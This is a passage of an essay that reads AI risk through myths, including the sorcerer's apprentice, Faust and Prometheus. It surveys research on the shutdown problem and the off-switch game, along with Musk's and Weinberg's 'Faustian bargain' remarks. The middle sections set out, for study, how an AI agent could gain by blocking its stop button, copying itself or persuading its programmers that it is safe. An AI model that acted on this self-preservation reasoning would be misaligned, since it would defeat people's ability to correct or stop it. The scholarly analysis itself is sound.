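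Learning makes the delay worse. After 10 to 20 hours of working and training, the checkers programs of the time could beat the people who had programmed them. People who leave the strategy to such a program also lose track of the steps it takes to reach its conclusions, which they would need to know to foresee harm in time to prevent it.

Wiener explained the problem with a comparison from neurology. A paralysed patient cannot stand because he cannot move his muscles. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand either, because he cannot sense where his limbs are or whether he is about to fall. Someone in charge of a fast machine can be in the ataxic patient's position, with a working switch but, as Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

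The owner of the bottle factory is the clearest case, since he could have stopped production on any day of the six months before he learned that he should. If the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day, he owns about 18 million unwanted bottles by then, and he would own 36 million if the machines ran twice as fast. The loss grows with the speed of the machines and the delay in the news, and a better off switch would change neither. This seems to be the strongest argument for fearing a process that outruns its operator, because everything in the factory works as designed.

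One reply is that nobody has to react quickly if another machine monitors the first. A float valve would have shut off the water to the apprentice's bath sooner than any sorcerer could, and the factory owner could have set a limit on stock. These safeguards work when somebody knows in advance which quantity to monitor, but like Wiener's fail-safe pump, they do not protect against dangers nobody foresaw.

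The apprentice is an odd example of ataxia, because he watches the water rise and knows exactly when he wants it to stop. He lacks the means to stop it, which puts him closer to the paralysed patient. Wiener adds a library to the ballad to make a point about speed. If the boy had had to look for the charm in his master's grimoires (books of spells), he might have drowned before he found it. Disney's Mickey Mouse is a better example of ataxia, since he is asleep while the room floods.

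Wiener expected trouble wherever two controllers work at very different speeds, whichever of them is faster. His last example is science, which moves so slowly that fifty years are like a day in a person's life. A scientist sees only a small part of the process and cannot easily tell whether it serves the ends he cares about, so he finds out too late. Wiener concluded that scientists have no right to assume that the faster they put new powers to use, the better.

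### The broom that is never certain

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the story its best-known technical reading. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* (Soares, 2017), the text of a talk at Google, treats Mickey as a programmer who gives the broom a scoring rule, 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The broom predicts the score of each available action and takes one that scores well.

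Two things then go wrong. The rule leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor, which is the same fault as the literal genie's. The second problem is harder to see. The broom may not stop once the cauldron is full, even though the rule gives no points per bucket and no amount of water can score more than 1. The broom cannot be certain that the cauldron is full, so it can only raise its *expected* score, which under this rule is the probability that the cauldron is full.

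Suppose the broom puts the probability that the cauldron is full at 99.9%. The cauldron might have a slow leak, or "full" might turn out to mean slightly above the brim. If one more bucket would raise the probability to 99.95%, the broom goes back to the well. The gain is tiny, but the rule deducts no points for the extra bucket or the puddle. The broom will keep fetching water as long as more water could reduce the remaining doubt.

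An engineer would probably add a penalty for each bucket. If the penalty is 0.001, a bucket that adds only 0.0005 to the broom's expected score is not worth fetching, so the broom stops, and this prevents the flood. But the broom would still try to become more certain that the cauldron is full, and it could look for a method that Mickey forgot to penalize, such as diverting the river. Soares says we wanted a broom that would, in some intuitive sense, "not try too hard", and he lists stating that precisely as an open research problem.

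He offers the broom as a replacement for the killer robots that usually illustrate articles about AI, and he makes the same contrast in the Nautilus interview *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator*. The broom carries out Mickey's program all too well and never turns against it.

### A button within the broom's reach

The usual response is that somebody can pull the plug, but the broom is more likely to fill the cauldron if it prevents this. Suppose that it has a 0.99 chance of success if nobody interferes, and that there is a 20% chance that Mickey will press a stop button first. Its chance of success falls to 0.8 × 0.99, or 0.792. Blocking the button raises the chance back to 0.99, a gain of 0.198, while carrying extra buckets could add at most 0.01. Even if blocking the button spoiled the job one time in ten, the chance of success would be 0.891, which is still higher than 0.792.

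The broom need not fear death to resist being stopped. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Soares thinks that a more capable system would find more inventive ways to keep running, such as copying itself to the internet or persuading its programmers that it was safe. He says that designers have to do extra work so that the system never searches for ways round the shutdown button, and that they should not run a program that would resist, even if they are sure its resistance would fail. He does not say that such systems would be impossible to shut down.

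This extra work is the shutdown problem, which is to design a system that pursues goals but neither resists being switched off nor tries to cause it. The most natural repair can fail in either direction. Mickey could rewrite the rule so that the broom scores 1 for a full cauldron while the button is up and 1 for being suspended once the button is down. If the broom is surer of suspending itself than of filling the cauldron, it now does best by getting Mickey to press the button. If he instead makes suspension worth only half a point, the broom does best by keeping him away from the button.

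He could try to balance the two exactly. Let *V* be the broom's expected score if nobody presses the button, and suppose he adjusts the rule so that a press is always worth *V* too. If *p* is the probability of a press, the broom's expected score is *pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*, which equals *V* whatever *p* is. The broom then has no reason to touch the button, but it also has no reason to keep it working, because *p* has dropped out of the sum and the broom plans as though nobody would ever press it. Soares points out that such a system would approve an update that deleted the button as dead code, or build helpers that ignored it. He wanted a button that works, a system with no incentive to control it, and a system that keeps it working. In 2017 he knew of no way to get all three.

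The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved a more general result. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the shutdown button is not pressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does not dispute most of the assumptions but doubts that the theorem shows how hard it would be to stop an AI on the way to a catastrophe. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk than leave it, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. An AI agent that gives some weight to people's wishes could likewise come to prefer shutdown when a person requests it, and the request would also be evidence that carrying on may end badly.

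Soares's broom cannot take a request in this way because its rule covers only a cauldron. Thorstad would say that the argument depends on this. Perhaps nobody can build an agent that always does what people want, but that is far from showing that an agent will cause a disaster after people have emphatically told it to stop. His dog does not always do what he wants, he writes, "but he will not eat me". This seems a fair objection to the theorem, but it is less reassuring about machines, because he also has to assume that training gives them something like the dog's regard for its owner, and only experiments can show how far it does.

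### The off-switch game

Russell's robot asks before it cooks the cat because it is unsure what people want. The same uncertainty gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents this idea as a small mathematical model. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it proposes and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to maximize the human's payoff, which the human knows but the robot does not.

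Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that its plan is worth +10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot does better by leaving her the switch, because she uses it only when the plan would do harm.

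Soares's broom also faced a 20% chance of being stopped, but this lowered its expected payoff because the stop had nothing to do with whether filling the cauldron was a good idea. Likewise, if lightning switched off the robot one time in five, its plan would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 instead of 4, and the robot would benefit from a lightning conductor. The robot benefits from letting someone who knows the payoff press the switch, because the press carries information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

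The theorem holds however confident the robot is, provided that the human chooses rationally and the robot leaves some chance that it is wrong. The condition on the human is a strong one. The paper remarks that if a driverless car is taking a toddler to nursery, it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch. How much human error the robot can allow for depends on how sure it is of itself. In the example above, suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than the 4 from acting without waiting only if *e* is below one third. The table repeats the calculation for surer robots with the same payoffs.

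| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | about 0.2% |

A robot that is certain what a human wants will let that human decide whether to switch it off only if the human never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a different model, where a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

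Designers can't just make the robot as doubtful as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more doubt than the evidence justifies reduces the value the robot produces, and does so more sharply when the robot has more actions to choose from. Other remedies have drawbacks too. Thorstad discusses one in which researchers train simple agents to have no preference between a short game and a long one. The agents collect coins in a grid and can press a button to prolong the game. If the long game held a thousand coins and the short one a single coin, a perfectly neutral agent would still pick the short one half the time. This drawback hardly matters for the apprentice's broom, which has only one bath to fill.

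### Where deferring stops paying

The most basic objection to the off-switch game is that it assumes the agent is already trying to maximise the human's payoff. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an agent to do this is an unsolved problem. For the game's solution to work on Soares's broom, the broom would have to care what Mickey wants and be unsure whether he wants a full cauldron. It is already unsure whether the cauldron is full, but that uncertainty is why it keeps fetching water.

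A robot with the right aim can still be wrong about what people might want. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible goals removes the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant features. The same kind of omission that leads Russell's robot to cook the cat can also make a robot ignore a person shouting at it to stop.

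A robot may also mishear the signal. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which a robot called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Rob sometimes mistakes her yes for no or her no for yes, an error rate of just over 1% is enough to make booking without asking the better choice.

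Neth also worries that Rob may not value learning. The result about free information assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. People might want a more cautious machine that gives special weight to the worst case, but such a machine can have reason to avoid information, because information is sometimes misleading. A machine that sensibly allows that it might update incorrectly also fails to meet the conditions of the result.

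Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only from the press of the switch. With other sources of information, a robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. It could also watch people for long enough to become very sure of what they want, which moves it down the table. This does little harm if it has learned correctly, but if it has learned something false, it stops deferring in exactly the cases for which people wanted the switch.

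*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) raises Wiener's problem again as an objection. It drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In its example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, and new code is worth −5 on the old system and +5 on the new one. If the assistant always asks, she does best to say yes only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.

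So an assistant that works for a perfectly rational person and wants exactly what she wants does best by sometimes acting without deferring to her. Garber and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, since she can then make every decision. But limited communication can make the assistant defer less often than it would with no communication. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to solve a version of this game by giving the machine a small set of separate goals, which suggests that the problem may be solvable.

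The off-switch game therefore addresses paralysis more than ataxia. It gives the machine a reason to let a well-informed person stop it, but does little to explain how she becomes well informed. The original game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by waiting for her, and Garber and colleagues cite later work showing that the main results depend on this assumption. Yet people often want a fast machine so that nobody has to wait. If each pause for approval reduced the robot's payoff in the first example by more than 4, it would do better not to ask.

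### The word and the master

Goethe's broom does not know that it has a master, and it cannot hide the word from him, pretend to have stopped or dodge the axe. The ballad illustrates a servant that keeps going, but nothing in it matches the broom that gains by blocking a button. Soares presents Mickey's attack on the broom as an attempt to pull the plug, and calls its failure realistic for systems that are good enough at modelling their surroundings. Nothing in the film suggests that the broom models Mickey, and its splinters would presumably have grown back even if a falling beam had smashed it. The film therefore adds no support to the calculation with 0.99 and 0.792, and a sceptic who points out that the broom is mindless has found a fault in the illustration but still has to rebut the calculation.

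Goethe's apprentice has only forgotten the word that stops the brooms. He knew it that morning, and it works at once on any number of them. This version is enough for Wiener's warning, since his machines have a switch and the question is when somebody will use it. Soares described a worse problem, that nobody had yet worked out what the word is. Lucian's Eucrates, who never learned the word, is a better match for that. The choice of version affects the advice, because Goethe's apprentice should write the word down and stay alert, while Eucrates should not have started the pestle at all.

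Finally, the ballad's master knows the word and comes home in time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in effect include him in their game as a human who knows what the plan is worth and can be consulted before the robot acts. Their theorem depends on this human as much as the ballad's happy ending depends on the master. Alice fills the role well enough for a hotel booking, because she knows better than any robot whether she would enjoy the hotel. But when a system has read ten thousand files overnight and proposes a change to all of them, the person with the switch may know less about the plan than the system does and may have only a few minutes to decide.

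## Faust, the summoned demon and the knowing bargain

Midas and the apprentice get into trouble because they don't foresee the consequences. Marlowe's Faustus asks a devil about hell, gets an honest answer and signs anyway, so better information would not have saved him. His story suits people who think that the builders of AI already know the danger. Showing the builders the flaw in their wish helps if they resemble Midas, but if they resemble Faustus, another warning adds nothing, and only different terms for the bargain, or somebody with the power to refuse it, would make a difference.

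### The man who was sure

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, to keep people from doing something very foolish. He followed this with the talk's most famous sentence: "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." In stories about summoning demons, he went on, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. The quotations follow the wording published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, whose advisory board Musk had joined some months earlier.

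Kedmey (2014) also reported Musk's call for regulation, at the end of a short article titled *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. The call had dropped out by July 2026, when Afifi-Sabet's *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon* presented the remark as a quotation of the day and took it to mean that any attempt to control such a machine would be futile, although in 2014 Musk was asking governments to try.

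The next year Musk co-founded OpenAI, saying people should develop advanced AI responsibly and with safeguards. He left its board in 2018 and later founded xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that he had also accepted that it might not be, saying "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

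A year later The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reported that AI could move Musk from "exhilaration to terror" in a day, but that he had decided to look on the bright side, a choice the magazine said "conveniently serves his own interests". He expected so much abundance within ten years that money would become meaningless. According to IBTimes UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years*, he also stood by his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe and saw no way to stop AI's momentum. He still wanted checks, but now he wanted leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, to have a week or two to inspect each other's models before release. Fortune reported that he wanted the government to act only if a company was not dealing with a flagged problem.

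In August 2026 Musk addressed the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays The Information's report that Musk told them AI will inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and so SpaceX's AI division must build it before anyone else does. Landymore thinks this makes no sense, because if nobody can control the AI, it shouldn't matter who builds it first. He adds that Musk did not even claim his company was the safest one to build it, as rivals such as Anthropic claim about themselves.

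The remark may make more sense than that. If a system is going to escape control, its character when it escapes could matter a great deal, and its builder has the most influence over that. Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*, a Romanian account of the same speech, reports him saying that SpaceXAI must be first to build a technology that does the controlling automatically. That would be a plan to set one demon to guard another. On either reading, Musk is building the system even though he expects to lose control of it, so he no longer resembles the man in his own story, who was sure his pentagram would hold.

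### Summoning and signing

The summoned demon and the Faustian bargain are different warnings, though people often treat them as one. In a summoning, the demon has a will of its own, and the summoner wrongly believes the protective circle will hold. In a bargain, nothing needs to go out of control. The devil in the 1587 chapbook serves Faust for the agreed twenty-four years and takes his soul on the agreed date. A society could make a ruinous bargain with AI systems that obeyed every order, for instance by handing over so much of its work and judgement that it could no longer manage without them.

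Marlowe's play contains both the summoned demon and the knowing bargain, which may be why people mix them up. Faustus overestimates the power of his spell, but he understands the contract he signs.

The two claims need different evidence. Testing the first means studying whether machines get past the limits that people set. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* reports that Musk used this kind of evidence in September 2026, when he pointed to OpenAI's July hacking test, in which the company attacked was Hugging Face, and argued that advanced enough models could break free of their restrictions. Testing the second means studying what people knew, what they received, and who bore the consequences.

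Blame also falls differently in the images of the demon and the bargain. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, a critical essay of September 2026, complains that talk about what AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. This seems a fair complaint about the demon, which makes it easy to blame the AI instead of its makers. It has less force against the bargain, because Faust signs the contract and is responsible for that choice.

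### The case that they know

The strongest evidence for a knowing bargain is what AI's builders say about their own work. Musk names a possible harm, estimates its probability and keeps building. The gains are already arriving, while any such harm would come later. Jacob Coxon worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning in September 2026. TRT Haber reports his claim that some of the people who build these models also seriously believe the models could kill humanity within ten years.

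On this view, users make a smaller version of the same deal. *Artificial Intelligence is Bad for Humanity*, a 2026 essay subtitled "Our Faustian Bargain", argues that AI is bad especially because it is so often extremely good at what it does, since a poor tool would simply fail. Graeff (2026), in *The AI Bargain*, leaves out the devil but predicts that AI will be "just good enough that we won't give it up". *Tech And Society's Faustian Bargain* (2025), from the journalist John Battelle's site, uses "Faustian bargain" more broadly, for a technology industry that has, in his view, captured finance.

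*Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly* ("What we gain and what we lose when we voluntarily give up control"), an essay in the Czech weekly Respekt, puts the offer to a whole society. It asks the reader to imagine a red button for Americans. If they press it, China gets so far ahead that they will have only a hazy idea of what happens at the economic and scientific frontier. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy, splendid entertainment and perhaps no need to work. They can never take back the control they give up. The essay asks whether you would press the button. The terms are stated openly, so anyone who accepts cannot complain later about the wording.

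Musk's figures can be used to check roughly whether such a deal could be rational. Let *G* be how good the abundance would be and *L* how bad the catastrophe would be, both compared with a world that refused the deal. At a 10% risk, going ahead is better on average if 0.9*G* is more than 0.1*L*, so the catastrophe must be less than nine times as bad as the abundance is good. At 20%, it must be less than four times as bad. Someone with a fatal illness might well accept such odds from a surgeon. Someone who counts everybody's children in *L* will struggle to keep it under four times *G*, and so to justify the deal at 20%, unless she thinks refusing would not lower the risk because others would build the same thing.

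The Contrarian's essay questions whether the bargain is a knowing one. Predictions of apocalypse inspire awe, which attracts funding, so the warnings may be partly salesmanship and tell us little about what builders believe. This doesn't explain Coxon's resignation well, or Musk's 2014 remark. Musk had no AI company of his own then, though he had invested in one, Vicarious, saying he wanted to keep an eye on the risks. Salesmanship could explain some of what executives say in 2026, when a warning can be both sincere and good for business, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two.

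### Weinberg's price

The phrase "Faustian bargain" has an older technical use, in nuclear energy. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had worked on the first reactors of the Manhattan Project, directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 1955 to 1973. "We nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society", he wrote in a 1972 paper, "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", which the nuclear engineer Nick Touran quotes in his notes on Weinberg's autobiography. Weinberg said that nuclear scientists offered an inexhaustible source of energy from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, and that even ordinary reactors were cheaper than fossil fuel and almost free of pollution. In return, society had to provide vigilance and long-lasting social institutions, to a degree that people were quite unaccustomed to.

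In this passage the nuclear people make the offer and set the terms, so they play the devil and society plays Faust. The terms are unusual for a pact with the devil. Faust has to suffer the disaster, whereas Weinberg's society has to prevent it, and nothing terrible happens as long as it keeps doing so.

In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, Weinberg explained in *Nuclear Energy* that the vigilance was mainly for the 15 billion curies of radioactivity inside a large working reactor. Only time can turn it off, and a reactor still gives out 8,500 kilowatts of heat a week after shutdown. He put waste among the lesser problems, though readers tend to assume he meant guarding it for thousands of years.

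Weinberg also saw that accidents would become more frequent as nuclear power spread. If the chance of a serious release is 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, 100 reactors will have one accident every 200 years on average. With 10,000 reactors, there will be one every two years, though no single reactor has become more dangerous. Weinberg didn't believe the public would put up with that. The 1-in-20,000 figure came from a 1975 study whose lead author thought it could be wrong by a factor of ten. Three Mile Island made Weinberg suspect that the figure was too low, because two closed valves and a series of operator errors had combined in a way that, as far as he could tell, the study had not considered.

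Weinberg's phrase was unwelcome in the nuclear industry. According to Touran's notes, Chet Holifield, a leading congressman angry about Weinberg's work on reactor safety, told him it might be time to leave nuclear energy, and Weinberg lost his post soon afterwards. If the bargain depended on vigilance, the industry had pushed out one of the people who provided it.

### What the terms would be for AI

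Weinberg's 1979 article lists six conditions for an acceptable nuclear future. They are a useful template because each one requires somebody to do something. The right-hand column gives the nearest AI equivalent of each.

| Weinberg's condition | His reason | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A few remote sites | Evacuation is easier, and large sites remember past mishaps | Few, closely watched places that run the most capable models, and tests cut off from the internet |
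| Better technology | Accidents per reactor must fall faster than reactors multiply | Harmful failures per task must fall faster than tasks multiply |
| Separate companies for generating power | Small utilities lack the skill and memory to run reactors | Operators whose main job is running powerful models safely |
| A professional cadre | The work is dull and the responsibility heavy, so pay and status must make up for it | Well-paid, trained people who monitor AI agents |
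| Heavy security | Saboteurs can cause serious accidents | Protection of models against theft and tampering |
| Public education | People must be able to compare radiation with other risks | A public that can tell a trivial AI failure from a grave one |

The second row seems to apply best to AI. If AI agents did something seriously harmful once in ten million tasks, and people gave them ten million tasks a day, there would be one such event a day. With ten times as many tasks, the same agents would cause ten a day.

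The first row does not apply well to AI. A reactor can supply electricity from behind a half-mile exclusion zone, but people want an AI agent because it has access to their files, accounts and bookings, so isolating it removes much of its usefulness. On the other hand, a model gives off no heat when nobody is running it. Reactors need care long after they stop earning money, whereas AI would need vigilance for as long as somebody ran it or kept a copy to run.

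Musk's proposal for inspections between rivals would cover a little of the second row. He told The Economist that "the competitors can keep each other honest". They might, but they could also go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. An inspection of a week or two is also short for something that has to work for decades. Weinberg was unsure whether public or private bodies would run reactors more safely, but he assumed there would be a regulator outside the industry.

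Longevity may be the hardest term of the bargain to meet. Weinberg had in mind institutions that outlast the people who run them. Within twelve years, Musk changed his mind about what governments should do and lost a court case against the laboratory he had co-founded. Judging AI's institutions by one entrepreneur would be unfair, but Musk has had more say over them than most people.

The comparison also weakens the claim that the bargain is a knowing one. Weinberg could describe the danger because he knew what was in the reactor and how it might get out, yet the best available estimate still left out the accident that happened. Nobody can derive Musk's 10% to 20% from known components in that way, so people who accept that risk have been warned but don't know the terms of the bargain.

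### A bargain for one

Users resemble Faust more than builders do, because a student who lets a chatbot write her essay makes the deal herself and bears most of the loss. Andrew Wachtel applies the myth to users in *The Faust Myth Foretells AI* (2025), an essay for Persuasion that compares three Fausts. He is president of inVision U, a university project in Kazakhstan that teaches students to combine human and artificial intelligence.

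Marlowe's Faustus is already a distinguished physician, whose prescriptions have saved whole cities from the plague. He gets a source of unlimited answers and wastes it. Wachtel thinks the danger is that someone who can ask for anything gives up the intellectual and moral work that would make the answers meaningful. Goethe's Faust wants insight without effort, then applies his new powers to love, where he has no expertise. Wachtel says many students do something similar with AI.

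Wachtel recommends the third, Adrian Leverkühn, the composer in Thomas Mann's 1947 novel *Doktor Faustus*. Mann's devil offers twenty-four years of heightened, feverish time. Leverkühn uses them to write brilliant music, which he can do because the devil's help adds to skill he has built over years of training, and because he keeps refining his work. Wachtel thinks Leverkühn would have found the deal fair, and hopes that students can do the same without burning out.

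In Mann's version, the bargain leads to much worse than burnout. The devil forbids Leverkühn to love. He loves his small nephew anyway, and when the boy dies in agony, he blames himself. He then loses his mind and lives another ten years without recovering. His friend tells the story from inside a Germany that has made a pact of its own. Anyone who adopts Mann's version as a model for education should at least mention these consequences.

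There is also a practical difficulty, because Leverkühn acquired his skill before the devil came to him. A first-year student who uses AI from the start may never do the exercises that would give her comparable skill. Wachtel criticises universities that pretend device-free exam rooms will prepare anyone for a world full of AI. He is probably right that they are not enough, but his own example seems to depend on some work of that kind, done slowly and alone.

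It is also doubtful that the student fully understands the bargain she is making. She knows that she did not write tonight's essay, but she can't easily see the effect of two hundred such evenings. You On AI's *The Faustian Bargain* attributes a more general version of this point to the media critic Neil Postman, that a technology's benefits are immediate and vivid while its losses come slowly, so a culture accepts the terms before it can understand them. If that is right, the student has still made a bargain, but Marlowe's Faustus is a poor comparison for her because he had read his contract.

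She is not the only one who loses by the bargain. Marlowe's Faustus saved cities from the plague as a doctor before he made it, and he presumably stopped doing so during the twenty-four years of pranks that followed.

### Who signs and who collects

When the bargain covers a whole society, the signature is the weakest part of the comparison with Faust. American nuclear power had something like a signature. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, and in 1957 it had the federal government insure them against damage claims, so the public, through its representatives, agreed to the deal and took on part of the cost. Most people exposed to the risks that Musk describes have agreed to nothing, and many have never used the product. His wish to be alive to see how it turns out may reconcile him to a bad ending, but it offers nothing to people who don't share his curiosity.

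According to Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, the physicist Freeman Dyson said that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, had made a Faustian bargain. Oppenheimer later suffered some consequences, but the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suffered first. They had no part in the bargain, so they resemble Goethe's Gretchen more than Faust.

The devil, like the signature, is a poor match for AI. Mephistopheles wants Faust's soul, so he profits from Faust's loss, and Faust cannot avoid it by being careful. An AI company gains nothing from a catastrophe that would ruin it too, and a model could do great harm without any intent to. The public faces a risk rather than a debt like Faust's, and people can reduce a risk without the other party's consent. This is the best reason to prefer Weinberg's use of "Faustian bargain" to the theological one.

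Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) also argues against halting AI development. An 1889 cartoon drew electricity as an "unrestrained demon" after a Western Union lineman died in a tangle of wires and his body smouldered for most of an hour in front of a crowd. Reason is glad that nobody responded with a moratorium. The example shows that people have seen demons in things they later learned to live with. But New York had unsafe overhead lines cut down, which left some streets dark, and companies moved their wires underground. Electricity also had no aims, so "demon" was only a figure of speech, and people disagree about whether the same is true for AI agents.

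Weinberg, at least, took the ending seriously. Touran notes that Weinberg, near the close of his autobiography, pointed out that Goethe's Faust was redeemed and quoted the angels' promise of salvation to anyone who keeps striving. Weinberg meant this as a reason for hope about nuclear energy, and someone building AI could make the same argument. In the play, though, Faust also needs the angels' help, and he needs Gretchen, whose life he destroyed, to plead for him in heaven.

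## Prometheus as thief and as benefactor

People who recommend AI often compare it to fire but hardly ever to Faust's pact, while others use the story of stolen fire as a warning. Both camps can find support in the Greek texts. Hesiod's Prometheus brings trouble on mankind by stealing fire, while the hero of *Prometheus Bound* saves mankind from a tyrant. People who fear AI worry that it will harm those who receive it, and people who promote it worry that others will die waiting for its benefits.

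### The harm of withholding fire

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defended AI in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay published on the firm's website in June 2023. He wrote that the fear of our own technology rising up to destroy us is "deeply coded into our culture", and traced it from Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the Terminator films. He supposes that such myths evolved to make people take the risks of new tools seriously, and he grants that fire can burn down whole cities. But he argues that its benefits were much larger, because it kept people warm and safe and became a foundation of civilisation. He thinks the myths leave out these benefits and stir up emotion where people need analysis.

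That October, Andreessen (2023) complained again in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that the myth of Prometheus "haunts our nightmares". Fortune (2023), in its report on the manifesto, likewise called the myth a cautionary tale. Andreessen calls himself an accelerationist, someone who wants technology to develop faster and thinks it wrong to slow it down. He attacks the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should be held back until there is good reason to think it safe, and says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first harnessed fire. He believes AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so he argues that any slowing of AI will cost lives and calls such deaths "a form of murder".

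The word "murder" is excessive, but the argument behind it is good. Delay has victims who are hard to see. If a drug that could have existed in 2030 arrives in 2032, nobody can name the patients it would have saved in between, whereas the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify. Officials who fear blame will therefore tend to be too slow.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI could prevent all of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if the delay lowered the probability of a catastrophe that killed everybody by more than 60 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If AI would save a million lives a year, the threshold falls to one in 8,000. Anyone who puts the risk of such a catastrophe at 10%, and thinks a year of safety work would lower it to 9%, should accept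 the delay on either assumption, unless they think a pause in one country would only move the work to another.

Andreessen's argument therefore works only if the risk is close to zero, and he says it is. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He says AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asks people who worry about AI what observation would prove them wrong. That was a fair question in 2023, and it applies to him too, because an experiment can count against the claim that AI systems stay under their owners' control.

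### The hero that Andreessen left out

Virginia Postrel, a writer on commerce and technology, is one of the "patron saints" whom Andreessen names at the end of the manifesto. She flatly rejects his reading in PRINT's *The Myth of Prometheus is Not a Cautionary Tale*, an essay first published in her newsletter. Zeus punishes Prometheus for loving mankind, she argues, so the punishment shows Zeus's tyranny, not the dangers of fire. The Greeks honoured Prometheus and celebrated craft. She finds it alarming that even a self-described techno-optimist has reversed the myth's meaning.

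She is right about *Prometheus Bound*, and by misreading it Andreessen missed his best illustration. The villain of the play is Zeus, a ruler who keeps a technology from people who need it, which is exactly Andreessen's complaint about regulators. Andreessen also writes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", and one of the earliest surviving uses of the Greek word behind "philanthropic" is in the play's opening scene, where Zeus's enforcer says that Prometheus must learn to give up his man-loving ways.

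Hesiod's version is harder to reconcile with Postrel's reading, because men suffer plagues as a result of the theft. But Zeus sends the plagues as revenge, and the fire itself burns only when people light it. None of the ancient versions contains the fear of a tool turning on its makers, which Andreessen attributes to the Greeks.

Promoters of technology owe much of their heroic Prometheus to Romantic poets. Byron wrote in 1816 that Prometheus's "Godlike crime was to be kind". Percy Shelley published *Prometheus Unbound* in 1820. In the lost Greek sequel to *Prometheus Bound*, Prometheus seems to have made peace with Zeus, an ending Shelley rejects in his preface as too feeble. Shelley's Prometheus takes back his curse on Jupiter (the Roman Zeus). Jupiter then falls from power, and people live without kings, classes or nations. The young Karl Marx, in the foreword to his doctoral dissertation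 of 1841, called Prometheus the most eminent saint and martyr in the philosophical calendar. In *Capital*, he used the chained Prometheus as an image of the worker, whom the growth of capital binds more firmly than Hephaestus's wedges held Prometheus to the rock.

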